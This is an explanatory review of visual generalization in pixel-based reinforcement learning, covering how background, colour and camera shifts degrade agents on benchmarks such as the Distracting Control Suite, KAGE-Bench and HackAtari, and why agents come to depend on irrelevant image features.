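# Visual distractors and background shifts in pixel-based reinforcement learning

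## What changes when only the picture changes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In pixel-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns about its surroundings only from camera images. Robots are the obvious application, since many carry cameras and few have exact measurements of everything around them.

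A pixel-based agent that does its task well in front of one background may do it badly in front of another, even though the body it controls, the physics and the goal are the same. Researchers study this problem under the names "visual generalization" and "robustness to visual distractors". A distractor is any image content that varies but is irrelevant to the task.

### A walker and a camera

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a collection of simulated control tasks for testing learning agents. The running example uses one of these tasks, in which a two-legged walker moves in a vertical plane. Eighteen numbers, the positions and velocities of the walker's parts, completely describe its situation and make up its latent state. At every step the agent picks an action, which consists of six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. In the walking task,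 the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, the sum of the rewards, runs from 0 to 1,000. A perfect score is usually out of reach, but according to *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the software, any score below 800 is clearly sub-optimal. Most algorithms use a discounted return during training, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

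A pixel agent receives images instead of the eighteen numbers. In the walker experiments of *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), each image was 64 by 64 pixels in colour, or 12,288 numbers. A single image does not show how fast a leg is swinging, so the standard fix is to stack three consecutive frames into one observation, as in *Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras* (2024).

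The policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical network for it. An encoder compresses the image through four convolutional layers into a representation of 50 numbers. A critic takes this representation and a candidate action and outputs a Q-value, which is the return it predicts if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In one of the two algorithm families the paper tests, a third part, the actor, outputs the action, and the encoder's weights change only in response to errors in the Q-values. No label marks which pixels belong to the walker and which to the wall behind it, so the encoder learns to separate them only if doing so helps to predict reward.

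### Same task, different rendering

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, give the problem a clean formal statement. Their benchmark is a simple side-scrolling video game, but the definitions fit the walker equally well. Three functions describe the environment:

- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
- r(s, a), the reward for that step;
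- O_ξ(o | s), the probability that state s appears as image o under the visual configuration ξ (the Greek letter xi).

The configuration ξ covers everything about how the scene looks, such as wall colour, lighting and camera position. A visual shift replaces ξ with another configuration ξ′ and leaves P, r and the starting conditions unchanged. Painting the wall behind the walker is a visual shift, but icing the floor is not, because it makes the walker's feet slip and so changes P. Stone and colleagues stay within this definition by altering colours, camera pose and background just before the simulator draws each image, without changing the physics.

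Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, use different notation for the same idea and define it a little more loosely, allowing slight differences in the dynamics. They treat the distractor as a function f applied to the image. If φ is the encoder, the agent acts on φ(image) in training and on φ(f(image)) at test time. One sufficient condition for success is that the encoder maps the original and altered images to the same 50 numbers, because the rest of the network then receives the same input and produces the same action.

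### A visual shift amounts to a change of policy

A pixel policy π(a | o) assigns action probabilities to images. To find out how the agent behaves in a given latent state, one has to average over the images which that state can produce. Cherepanov and colleagues call the result the induced state policy:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

When there is a continuum of images, an integral replaces the sum. The paper's central theorem is that, for policies that react only to the current image, running π through the renderer O_ξ gives latent states and actions exactly the same joint probabilities as running π_ξ directly on the latent state.

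Given the state, the renderer samples an image and the policy samples an action from that image. Summing over the possible images gives π_ξ(a | s). The next state depends only on the current state and action, through P, which is the same for every ξ. So acting from images under ξ and following π_ξ directly from the state, with the same starting distribution, produce the same distribution over states and actions. The return is a function of states and actions, so its expected value is also the same. If the walker scores less after a visual shift, the loss is exactly the difference in expected return between two policies, π_ξ and π_ξ′, in the same task.

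A toy version of the walker shows the arithmetic. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) Suppose there are only two latent states, upright and tipping, and two actions, stride and brace. Striding is right when the walker is upright, bracing when it tips. After the right action the walker is upright at the next step; after the wrong one it is tipping. Each upright step earns a reward of 1. The wall behind the walker is either grey or brick, which makes four possible images, and the agent has learned the following policy:

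| Image | Probability of stride | Probability of brace |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, grey wall | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tipping, grey wall | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Upright, brick wall | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tipping, brick wall | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In front of the grey wall, the agent takes the right action nine times in ten in either state, so the walker is upright 90% of the time and the return over 1,000 steps is about 900. In front of the brick wall, the induced policy is to stride nine times in ten, whatever the posture. If u is the long-run share of upright steps, then u = 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u), which gives u = 0.5 and a return of about 500. Programming the same rule directly into the simulator, without any camera images, would give the same return.

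The averaging affects the return once the background varies. Suppose the wall is grey or brick with equal probability at each step. In the tipping state, the induced probability of bracing is ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5, while the upright state is unaffected. Then u = 0.9u + 0.5(1 − u), so u is about 0.83 and the return about 833. If the wall is instead chosen by a coin toss once per episode, half the episodes return 900 and half 500, for an average of 700. The share of brick images is the same in both cases, but a walker that stumbles in front of a flickering wall soon gets a grey image and recovers, while one that stumbles in a brick episode sees only brick until the episode ends. Benchmarks with a fixed configuration per episode therefore have to average the returns, not the policies. Cherepanov and colleagues define expected performance this way, and when they test on a mixture of background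 colours, they give each colour its share of whole episodes.

The identity predates *KAGE-Bench*. Müller and Montúfar (2021) use the same composition of observation mechanism and policy, which they call the "effective policy", in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, a mathematical study of decision problems with incomplete information. *KAGE-Bench* adds an inference from the identity: if two configurations differ in only one visual respect, that difference accounts for the whole change in behaviour.

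The restriction to policies without memory matters less than it may seem. The main agents in *KAGE-Bench* satisfy it because they act on a single frame. The walker's agent acts on three frames, but Müller and Montúfar point out that one can model a policy with finite memory as a memoryless one by adding the memory to the state. If the background is a still wall, the state can be the last three latent states, which the renderer turns into the three frames. If a video plays behind the walker, the state must also include the position in the video, because the video's frames follow one another in order.

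Even if the task is unchanged, a good pixel policy may no longer exist. Müller and Montúfar call a system fully observable when no two latent states can produce the same observation. A brick wall leaves every posture of the walker distinguishable, so the score of 500 in the toy example is a defect of the learned policy, and a better one could score 900. Near-darkness can make different postures look identical, as can a crowd of shapes that match the controlled figure, which is one of the shifts in *KAGE-Bench*. Every pixel policy then has to treat those postures alike. The theorem applies whether or not different postures remain distinguishable, and a falling score alone does not show how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided.

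### The generalization gap, and how it misleads

The usual summary of the damage is the generalization gap: expected return under the training conditions minus expected return under the shifted ones,

Δ(π) = J(π; training) − J(π; test).

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition, which gives 900 − 500 = 400 for the toy walker.

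A second agent chooses between stride and brace by a fair coin toss on every image. It is upright half the time in front of either wall, so it returns 500 in both cases and has a gap of zero. Judged by the gap alone, it generalizes perfectly, but it never does better than the first agent and does far worse in front of the grey wall. Kirk and colleagues warn more generally that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero. A method can also narrow the gap merely by lowering the training score, and a shifted environment that happens to be easier can hide a real weakness.

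They still find the gap useful because benchmark tasks often bear little resemblance to the job an agent will eventually do, and a small gap gives some assurance that the agent's score will not collapse on deployment. They recommend judging methods first by performance under the test conditions and reporting the gap alongside. That seems right, but the training score should be in the same table, because without it a reader cannot tell whether a small gap reflects robustness or poor performance in both settings.

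Another drawback of return is that it combines several quantities, which in *KAGE-Bench* are forward progress and penalties for jumping, idling and time spent. *KAGE-Bench* therefore also reports distance covered, progress as a fraction of the course, and whether the agent finished. All of these depend only on the latent trajectory, so the theorem applies to them as well. Some agents keep moving forward after a visual shift but no longer complete the course, which distance alone would largely hide. Completion rate can also mislead on its own. A policy that holds down "right" and "jump" regardless of the image finishes 59% of episodes, but its return is about −5,000, worse than the −3,892 of purely random play.

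### Distractors in training, or only at the test

Two experiments can share the same walker and the same brick wall and still measure different abilities, depending on when the wall first appears.

In a zero-shot test, the agent trains in a clean scene and then meets the altered one with no further learning. Kirk and colleagues use the term strictly, excluding any training in, or data from, the test environments. In the toy example, an agent trained only in front of the grey wall never uses the two brick rows of the table, so any numbers in those rows give the same training return. The policy above therefore scores as well in training as an ideal one that braces whenever the walker tips. A real network fills in the missing rows by extrapolating from what it has learned, but the training reward does not constrain how. Good extrapolation has to come from something outside the clean training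 data, such as the architecture, artificial edits to the images, or an encoder pretrained on other pictures. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that generalization is hopeless without some assumption about how training and test environments are related.

If the brick wall is already there during training, the agent can learn by trial and error to ignore it. The agent now loses reward when the walker tips in front of bricks and strides, and changing that row of the table raises its return from 500 to 900 in brick episodes. Whether it can learn this within a reasonable amount of training has to be tested by experiment. Stone and colleagues distinguish this setting from domain randomization, in which engineers deliberately vary a simulator's appearance to make the agent more robust. Their distractors are part of the problem, and the agent can't switch them off or request more of them.

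The generalization gap is of little help here because, if the test repeats the training conditions, it is zero by construction, however badly the agent walks. It is more informative to compare the agent with one trained and tested in a clean scene, which gives a ceiling for performance, and with one that could see nothing useful, which gives a floor. Stone and colleagues obtained the floor by turning the camera backwards, so that the images held no information about the task.

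Many experiments include distractors in training and then test agents with new ones. Stone and colleagues trained agents with up to 60 background videos and tested them on those videos and on 30 others. The "unseen" videos in such a test are new clips of a familiar kind, so they are less demanding than a first encounter with any moving background. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) notes that most earlier work on behavioral metric learning, one family of remedies, trained only on greyscale natural videos and tested on unseen videos of the same kind. Its own experiments separate training distractors from test distractors to measure performance on familiar and unfamiliar kinds separately.

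Training with distractors tests whether an agent can pick out what matters to the task in images full of irrelevant change. Testing it on new distractors of a familiar kind shows whether it learned to ignore that kind or only the particular examples it saw. Zero-shot testing after training in a clean scene shows how a policy behaves on images its rewards gave no information about. This last protocol is still in regular use. For example, *VIGOR* (2026) trains in clean scenes and then tests on seven types of distraction in the control suite and ten altered scenes in a robot-arm simulator.

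A remedy for one of these problems can be useless for another. A method that discards features that don't predict reward needs irrelevant features to vary during training. If the background never changes, the method has nothing to discard. Success with video backgrounds in training is therefore no evidence that the agent could handle a background it has never seen, such as a brick wall.

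## How far do agents fall, and which changes hurt most?

For years, researchers could not use the standard benchmarks to measure how much visual changes hurt agents, or which changes hurt most, because the images contained almost nothing irrelevant to the task. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the camera, lighting and background stay fixed, so every change in the image reflects a change in something that matters to the task, as Stone and colleagues point out. An agent can therefore react to every pixel there without performing worse.

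### Driving videos behind Atari games

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) made an early attempt to give agents visual distractions to ignore. They objected that agents were learning in very small worlds. The code of some Atari games is less than 100 kilobytes, and the core of MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for the walker, is about one megabyte. A robot's stereo camera, by comparison, produces more than ten megabytes every second. Recorded video was an easy way to add some of that complexity without changing the game.

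Their procedure relies on the black backgrounds of Atari games. In each frame, a program replaces every pixel whose red, green and blue values are all zero with the matching pixel from a video frame. The videos show cars driving and come from Kinetics, a public collection of clips. Consecutive game frames get consecutive video frames, so the background moves smoothly. Training and testing draw at random from the same 840 videos, so the benchmark measures how well an agent learns amid distraction and is not a zero-shot test.

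Zhang and colleagues also laid videos over the floor in four MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated bodies learn to run, hop or swim. They found that the learned policies were open-loop, meaning that the agents completely ignored the image. Presumably a fixed rhythm of joint movements was enough to earn the reward. Such a policy has a generalization gap of zero, as the coin-tossing walker did. Zhang and colleagues left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark. Their finding is a reason to compare any score earned with a distracting background to what an agent could earn on the same task without using the image.

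### The Distracting Control Suite

In 2021, Stone and colleagues added adjustable distractions to six tasks of the control suite, including the walker. Each kind of distraction can be set from 0 (the ordinary scene) to 1.

The camera can swing sideways and upwards around the body, rotate about its line of sight, and move closer or further away. It keeps pointing at the body or, in tasks with a fixed camera, at the body's starting position. The limit for each angle is 90 degrees times the scale. A scale of 0.2 allows angles of up to 18 degrees and a distance between 0.9 and 1.3 times the original.

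The colour control changes the colour of every body in the simulation. Its scale is the most that any red, green or blue value can differ from the original, where 1 is the full range.

The suite projects clips from DAVIS 2017, a collection of short videos, onto the scene's backdrop. Most tasks get a transparent or partly transparent floor so that the video shows through, but the walker keeps its solid floor because the floor matters to walking. The number of different videos and the video's weight in the blend with the original backdrop control the difficulty.

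All three distractions have a static and a dynamic version. In the static version, the program randomly picks a camera position, a set of colours and one video frame at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end. In the dynamic version, the camera drifts along a random path, the colours shift gradually, and the video plays forwards and then backwards to avoid sudden cuts.

Stone and colleagues tested SAC (soft actor-critic), which trains an actor to choose actions, and QT-Opt, which searches for the action with the highest Q-value. Neither algorithm learned well from unaugmented images. After 500,000 steps in scenes without distractors, the mean score over the six tasks was 265 for SAC and 372 for QT-Opt. Adding RAD, which crops each training image at random, raised the scores to 836 and 820. DrQ, which averages over two random crops, did about as well.

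#### Trained clean, tested with distractions

In the zero-shot part of the study, the agents trained in clean scenes and then met one kind of distraction at a time. The best methods lost half their score at these points:

- a camera scale of 0.2;
- a colour scale of 0.6;
- a background weight below 0.1.

These agents could tolerate quite large changes of colour, a modest change of viewpoint and almost no change of background. The background result is the most striking of the three, because a video with a weight below 0.1 is only faintly visible over the original backdrop. However, the scales have no common unit, so the numbers do not mean that backgrounds are six times as harmful as colours.

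Static and dynamic distractions had the same effect. The toy walker could recover in front of a flickering wall because familiar grey frames kept returning, but a smoothly playing video contains no such frames.

Training with the distractions helped agents a lot with background changes, somewhat with camera changes and hardly at all with colour changes. With more training videos, agents did worse on those videos and better on new ones, but the improvement on new videos soon levelled off. For camera and background, training with moving distractions worked better than training with still ones, possibly because the agent then sees a new variation in every frame and not just in every episode.

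#### Three distractions at once

Stone and colleagues then combined all three into a benchmark with two levels. The easy level has camera and colour scales of 0.1 and four background videos; the medium level has scales of 0.2 and eight videos. Agents train and test under the same distractions, so the scores show how much these interfere with learning. For QT-Opt with RAD, the mean scores were as follows:

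| Condition | Mean of six tasks | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| No distractions | 820 | 648 |
| Easy, static | 317 | 128 |
| Easy, dynamic | 343 | 109 |
| Medium, static | 165 | 63 |
| Medium, dynamic | 103 | 64 |

In the medium dynamic setting, the best methods barely outperformed a blind baseline whose camera faces backwards and shows nothing relevant. A score of 103 therefore overstates the remaining skill, even though it is only about an eighth of the original score. The agents also walked so little in this setting that the ranking of methods on the walker task is almost meaningless. QT-Opt, for example, scored 112 on the walker without cropping and 64 with it, although cropping is what makes the method work in clean scenes.

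The fall is also larger than the separate effects of the three distractions would suggest. In the medium dynamic setting, QT-Opt with RAD kept 0.52 of its clean score with camera changes alone, 0.91 with colour changes alone and 0.83 with video backgrounds alone. If each distraction removed a fixed share of whatever score was left, the three together would leave

0.52 × 0.91 × 0.83 = 0.39,

or about 320 points out of 820. The measured score of 103 is only 0.13 of the clean one. The easy dynamic setting shows a smaller shortfall, with 0.68 predicted and 0.42 measured. Stone and colleagues made sixteen such comparisons, across four methods, two levels and both versions, and the measured score fell below the product in every one.

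The true interaction is probably stronger than these ratios suggest, because part of every score is reward that an agent can earn without seeing the body, and no distraction can remove that part. However, all of these agents trained under the distractions for a fixed 500,000 steps. The combination may slow learning so much that the agents never get started, in which case longer training would recover some of the loss. The experiment does not separate slow learning from a lasting limit, or show whether an agent already trained without distractions would suffer the same interaction. It does rule out estimating the combined effect by testing each distraction alone and multiplying the results.

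### A standard zero-shot protocol

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2021) introduced another test on the control suite, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Agents train only in the ordinary scene, then perform the same task zero-shot in scenes with random colours and in scenes with a video playing in the background. The score is the return under each kind of change.

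Hansen and Wang's benchmark resembles the one from Stone and colleagues, with tasks from the same suite and videos playing behind the same bodies. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, though, because agents in Stone and colleagues' combined benchmark have half a million steps to learn to ignore the video, and agents under Hansen and Wang's protocol don't train with it at all.

### One change at a time

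When textures, lighting and layout all change together, as they can in a large suite such as RL-ViGen, nobody can tell which of them caused a failure. Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench (2026) to address this, giving up realism so that they could control each change separately.

In their game, a figure runs and jumps along a course while the screen scrolls. The agent receives one image of 128 by 128 pixels and chooses among eight combinations of left, right and jump. A run counts as a success if the figure covers 490 units of distance, and a near-perfect run covers about 500.

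Each of the benchmark's 34 pairs has a training configuration and a testing configuration that differ in exactly one visual parameter. For every pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents from different random seeds for 25 million steps each. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and added no special protection against visual shifts. At regular intervals, they ran 128 episodes in both configurations.

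| What changes | Pairs | Success in training scene | Success in test scene | Success lost | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the controlled figure | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
| Other figures and shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% | 30% |
| Colour of the course layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80% | 21% |
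| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% | 12% |

Filters reduce the success rate most, with backgrounds only fourth, but backgrounds reduce the distance travelled most. Under a filter, the agent usually keeps moving but makes some mistake before the end, while in front of an unfamiliar background it often makes hardly any progress.

The averages also combine changes with very different effects. Among the distractor pairs, adding other characters in 27 different designs did not reduce success, while adding seven shapes that matched the controlled circle reduced it by 92%. Because the matching shapes can hide the controlled circle, some of that drop may be unavoidable for any policy that receives only a single frame.

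The background average is more misleading still, because no background pair comes anywhere near 53%. Half of the ten pairs train in front of plain black, and these lose between 92% and 99% of their success. The other half train in front of several colours or a picture, and none of them loses more than 19%:

| Training background | Test background | Success in training scene | Success in test scene | Success lost |
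|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Black | 128 pictures | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 19% |
| One picture | Another picture | 0.94 | 0.85 | 10% |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 0.77 | 0.78 | about 0 |

Even within one game and one algorithm, how much a new background hurts depends on what the agent saw in training. An agent trained only on a black background fails on flat purple, although flat purple has no movement, no edges and nothing that could be mistaken for an obstacle. A single training picture supplies many colours and edges, and three pictures were enough to eliminate the loss of success. However, that last result is for a new background of the same kind the agents had trained on, and Cherepanov and colleagues did not test whether the same agents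 could handle random noise.

Even the agents that trained on one picture did worse. Their success rate fell by only a tenth, but their return dropped from −28 to −198, so they were finishing the course less efficiently.

#### Two cautions about the scores

For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues record the highest value each measure reaches at any point in training, separately for the training and test scenes. The best success rate in front of purple may therefore come from a different stage of training than the best success rate in front of black. They did this to find out how much transfer the method can achieve at all, without relying on an arbitrary stopping point. But somebody who deploys an agent cannot pick the version that does best in an unseen scene, so the test figures are optimistic for that use. An average success of 0.01 means roughly one completed episode in 128 at the best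 point in the run.

A fixed policy that constantly holds down "right" and "jump" completes 59% of episodes. In the test scene, trained agents match that rate in only one row of the first table, the one for changes to the controlled figure. Under a filter, a trained agent finishes 11% of episodes. By this measure, the altered images not only withhold information but also lead the agent into mistakes that a policy ignoring the images would avoid. Agents under filters still earn a higher average return, −652 against about −5,000 for the fixed policy, so they have kept some useful behaviour that the completion rates barely reflect.

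Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a trial run with the same PPO agent, so the set would range from harmless to severe. A different choice of pairs would have given different averages, and they warn against treating the order of the rows as a general ranking. They also tried several augmentation methods on the hardest pairs, and large losses remained even where augmentation helped. The game is stylized and has no changes of viewpoint.

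### Atari games that people find no harder

A drop in score is hard to interpret if the altered task may be harder than the original. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using changes that made games easier, or at least no harder for a person, and checking that people could still play them.

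The code of the original Atari games is proprietary, so HackAtari changes the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. It includes more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one, the cars in *Freeway* stand still while the player's chicken crosses the road. In another, the deadly monkeys and coconuts disappear from *Kangaroo*. These changes alter what happens next in the game, so they are not visual shifts, and an agent may fail at them for reasons unrelated to vision. Other variations change only colours, and Blüml and colleagues give the raw scores for those.

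The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. Besides PPO, they included DQN, the 2015 algorithm that was the first to learn many Atari games from pixels with a single design, and IMPALA, which was built for training across many machines. The scores are averages over the middle-scoring half of 30 episodes, which reduces the influence of lucky or unlucky ones.

| Change of colour | PPO | IMPALA | DQN |
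|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 92 → −2 |
| *Breakout*: all blocks turn red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 123 → 144 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 123 → 4 |
| *River Raid*: altered game colours | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 14,030 → 439 |
| *Freeway*: all cars turn black | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 27 → 10 |

In *Boxing* the score is the number of punches landed minus the number received, so an agent that used to win almost every exchange is now no better than its opponent. In the two *Breakout* rows, PPO's score does not fall when the blocks change, but it drops almost to zero when the ball and paddle do. Returning the ball requires knowing where the ball and paddle are, while the colour of the blocks is mostly unnecessary. However, the score of i-DQN, a recent variant of DQN, fell from 259 to 103 when only the blocks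 changed.

Agents given the positions or outlines of objects instead of raw pixels largely withstood the recolourings. One version that saw a black-and-white mask of each object scored 96 in *Boxing* both before and after recolouring. This is expected, since a mask contains no colour, but it confirms that the PPO agent's collapse came from how it processed the image and not from a hidden change in the game. But the object-based agents also failed on most variations that changed the rules.

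For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online, without selecting for skill at games. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then one variation, for 15 minutes each. Human scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze. People's scores rose with the recoloured boxer and the recoloured ball and paddle, the changes that ruined the agents' scores. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

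The comparison may favour the human players. They all played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, so some of the rise in their scores may be ordinary improvement. They also kept learning while they played the variation, which the agents could not do. Having a group play the variation first, or analysing only each person's opening minutes, would have measured zero-shot performance more fairly. These objections affect how much people improved, but they do not explain how a change of colour that doesn't trouble a casual player could reduce an agent's *Breakout* score by 99%.

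### Why colour looks mild in one suite and severe in another

In the Distracting Control Suite, agents trained without distractions handled colour changes better than any other distraction. But in KAGE-Bench, a filter that rotates every hue by 180 degrees cut PPO's success by 99%, and in *Boxing*, repainting one figure was enough to ruin the agent's play. These findings are compatible only because the experiments changed colour in quite different ways.

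The size of the change explains part of the difference. Stone and colleagues draw each new colour at random from a range around the original. At a scale of 0.6, the red, green and blue values can each shift by up to 0.6 but shift by about half that on average, and the reported score averages over mild and severe draws. The KAGE-Bench filters apply one large change to every image. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees replaces each colour with its opposite, and setting the saturation to zero removes colour.

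The choice of measure has at least as much influence. When Cherepanov and colleagues removed colour saturation, the distance their agents covered fell by 13%, from 499 to 436, while the same agents' success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.02. A run counts as a success only if it reaches 490, so runs that end just short get no credit. The control suite has no such threshold. Its walker receives reward at every step for being upright and moving, so a clumsier walk lowers the score but does not reduce it to zero. If KAGE-Bench reported distance alone, its filters would look about as mild as the colour changes in the control suite.

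Which object changes colour also matters. In KAGE-Bench, painting the controlled figure pink instead of teal reduced PPO's success by 14%, while painting the course red instead of cyan reduced it by 63%. The agent has to see where the platforms end to time a jump, and the figure may be easier to locate because the agent's actions move it. In *Breakout* the essential objects are the ball and the paddle. An average over many repainted objects, such as the one reported for the control suite, mixes colours that the policy depends on with colours that it does not.

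Some agents never see colour. Blüml and colleagues convert each frame to greyscale before their PPO agents receive it, so the red boxer can only have confused those agents by being lighter or darker than the original. An agent trained on greyscale images should likewise barely be affected when KAGE-Bench removes saturation, the change that took PPO from 1.00 to 0.02, but any repainting that alters brightness could still hurt it.

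## Why do agents come to depend on the background?

An agent can earn full reward in training without separating the walker from the wall behind it. The policy may use information from the wall and then fail when that information disappears. Alternatively, the wall may be useless to the policy, but the encoder may respond badly to pixels it has never processed. In both cases, one wrong action can leave the walker in a worse position for the next, so small errors can build up over an episode.

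### Scenery that tracks progress

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of a policy using irrelevant information in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a side-scrolling game that rewards the agent for moving right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an agent's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game is deterministic, so the timer is a good guide to the character's progress within a training level.

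Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Song and colleagues then trained agents on the normal image with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small convolutional network NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper IMPALA network, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain is modest, but the rectangle removed only one misleading feature. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and textures, which move backwards as the character moves forwards. The test levels also have new layouts, so the remaining difficulty is not all due to appearance.

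Song and colleagues use the term "observational overfitting" for a policy's reliance on image features that correlate with progress in the training levels but not in other levels.

### Why training splits the credit

Two numbers are enough to reproduce the problem. Let s be the feature that matters and b a feature of the background. The correct action equals s, and throughout training b happens to equal s as well. The policy is

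a = w₁s + w₂b.

Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives perfect actions in training. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates because they multiply identical numbers, so both end at ½. This is also the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is ½, compared with 1 for the ideal policy, which has weights 1 and 0.

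If b becomes 0 at test time, the output is s/2, half the correct action. If b becomes −s, the output is zero. More copies of the misleading feature increase the error. With nine background features equal to s, each of the ten weights ends at 0.1, and blanking the background leaves a tenth of the correct action. Real backgrounds often fill many more pixels than the body does, although a convolutional network treats pixels less independently than this example does.

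Varying the background across training levels weakens the agent's dependence on it. Suppose there are two training levels, each with its own background feature that equals s in that level and 0 in the other. The weight on s plus the weight on either background feature must then equal 1, and the minimum-norm solution puts a weight of ⅔ on s and ⅓ on each background feature. With m such levels, the weight on s is m/(m + 1).

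Song and colleagues prove this result for a one-step problem in linear control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost is quadratic. Their agent receives two sets of numbers. One set mixes the state's components the same way in every level, while the other uses a new random mixture for each level. Both sets fully determine the state, so in a single training level the policy can use either set or any blend of the two.

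When the state has 10 numbers and the background has 1,000, the minimum-norm policy trained on one level has an expected cost on new levels that is about 25% of the cost of doing nothing. Training on ten levels reduces this to below 1%. The proof assumes that the backgrounds of different training levels do not overlap, which makes them easier to separate than real scenery.

In full control problems, which have many steps, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions, whereas extra dimensions hardly matter in the one-step formula. Adding more linear layers reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can't represent anything a single layer can't. The dependence on the background therefore comes partly from how training moves through the possible solutions, not only from which solutions the network can represent.

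The same pattern appeared with images. Song and colleagues turned the states of simulated control tasks into artificial images. Half of each image followed a rule common to all levels, and the other half followed a rule specific to the level. NatureCNN generalized worst, IMPALA better and an enlarged IMPALA best. The order was the same in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels.

They then showed the networks only the level-specific half, so the agents could succeed only by memorizing each level. In a linear-control task, NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and the enlarged IMPALA could not memorize even 2. The enlarged IMPALA, which generalized best, was the worst at memorizing backgrounds despite having the most parameters.

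A high training score in CoinRun is a poor guide to performance on new levels. Sixteen network designs trained on 100 levels scored 9 or 10 in training and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels. But CoinRun levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so the drop does not measure dependence on the background alone.

### Backgrounds the encoder has never processed

A background can cause errors even if it was never informative. In the two-number example, suppose that b is 0 throughout training, like a black pixel. The update to w₂ is proportional to b, so w₂ stays at its random starting value, say 0.7. The weight w₁ goes to 1, and the policy is perfect in training. When b becomes 1 at test time, the output is s + 0.7. The extra 0.7 comes from the starting weight, which training never corrected, rather than from anything the policy learned about b.

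Song and colleagues' one-step theorem includes this effect as a separate term. Training on ten levels uses only 100 of the 1,000 background directions and leaves the starting weights in the other 900 unchanged. When those weights start with a standard deviation of 1, as in the paper's illustration, they add a cost of 50 on new levels, whereas doing nothing has a cost of only 5. The minimum-norm part of the same policy has a cost of about 0.05. The added cost is proportional to the variance of the starting weights, so smaller starting weights reduce it.

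An image encoder is less exposed than this, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere and the walker's own pixels train them. But nothing forces the encoder to keep its representation of the walker stable when those filters respond to a new texture. This explains why agents trained on a plain black background in KAGE-Bench failed on a plain purple one. A learned correlation between background and progress cannot explain that failure, because the training background never changed.

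Experiments that swap parts between agents also suggest that the dependence on the background lies in the encoder. *R3L* and *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, both from 2024, use relative representations, which describe an image by its similarity to a set of reference images. Separately trained encoders can then produce comparable outputs. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, a racing policy, which converts the representation into steering, was trained with one background colour and worked with an encoder trained on another with little or no loss of performance, so only the encoder had to suit the new colour.

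However, each encoder had already been trained on its test colour, so exchanging parts does not solve the zero-shot problem. In *R3L* (2024), an ordinary agent trained on several colours still failed on a new one, whereas the KAGE-Bench agents trained on three colours kept most of their success.

*Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (2021) adapts an agent after the background has changed by making the overall distribution of its features match the distribution from training. The method uses no rewards, and images collected by acting at random were enough for good performance. Such images don't show how to do the task, so the original policy must have retained usable behaviour that the altered features had disrupted.

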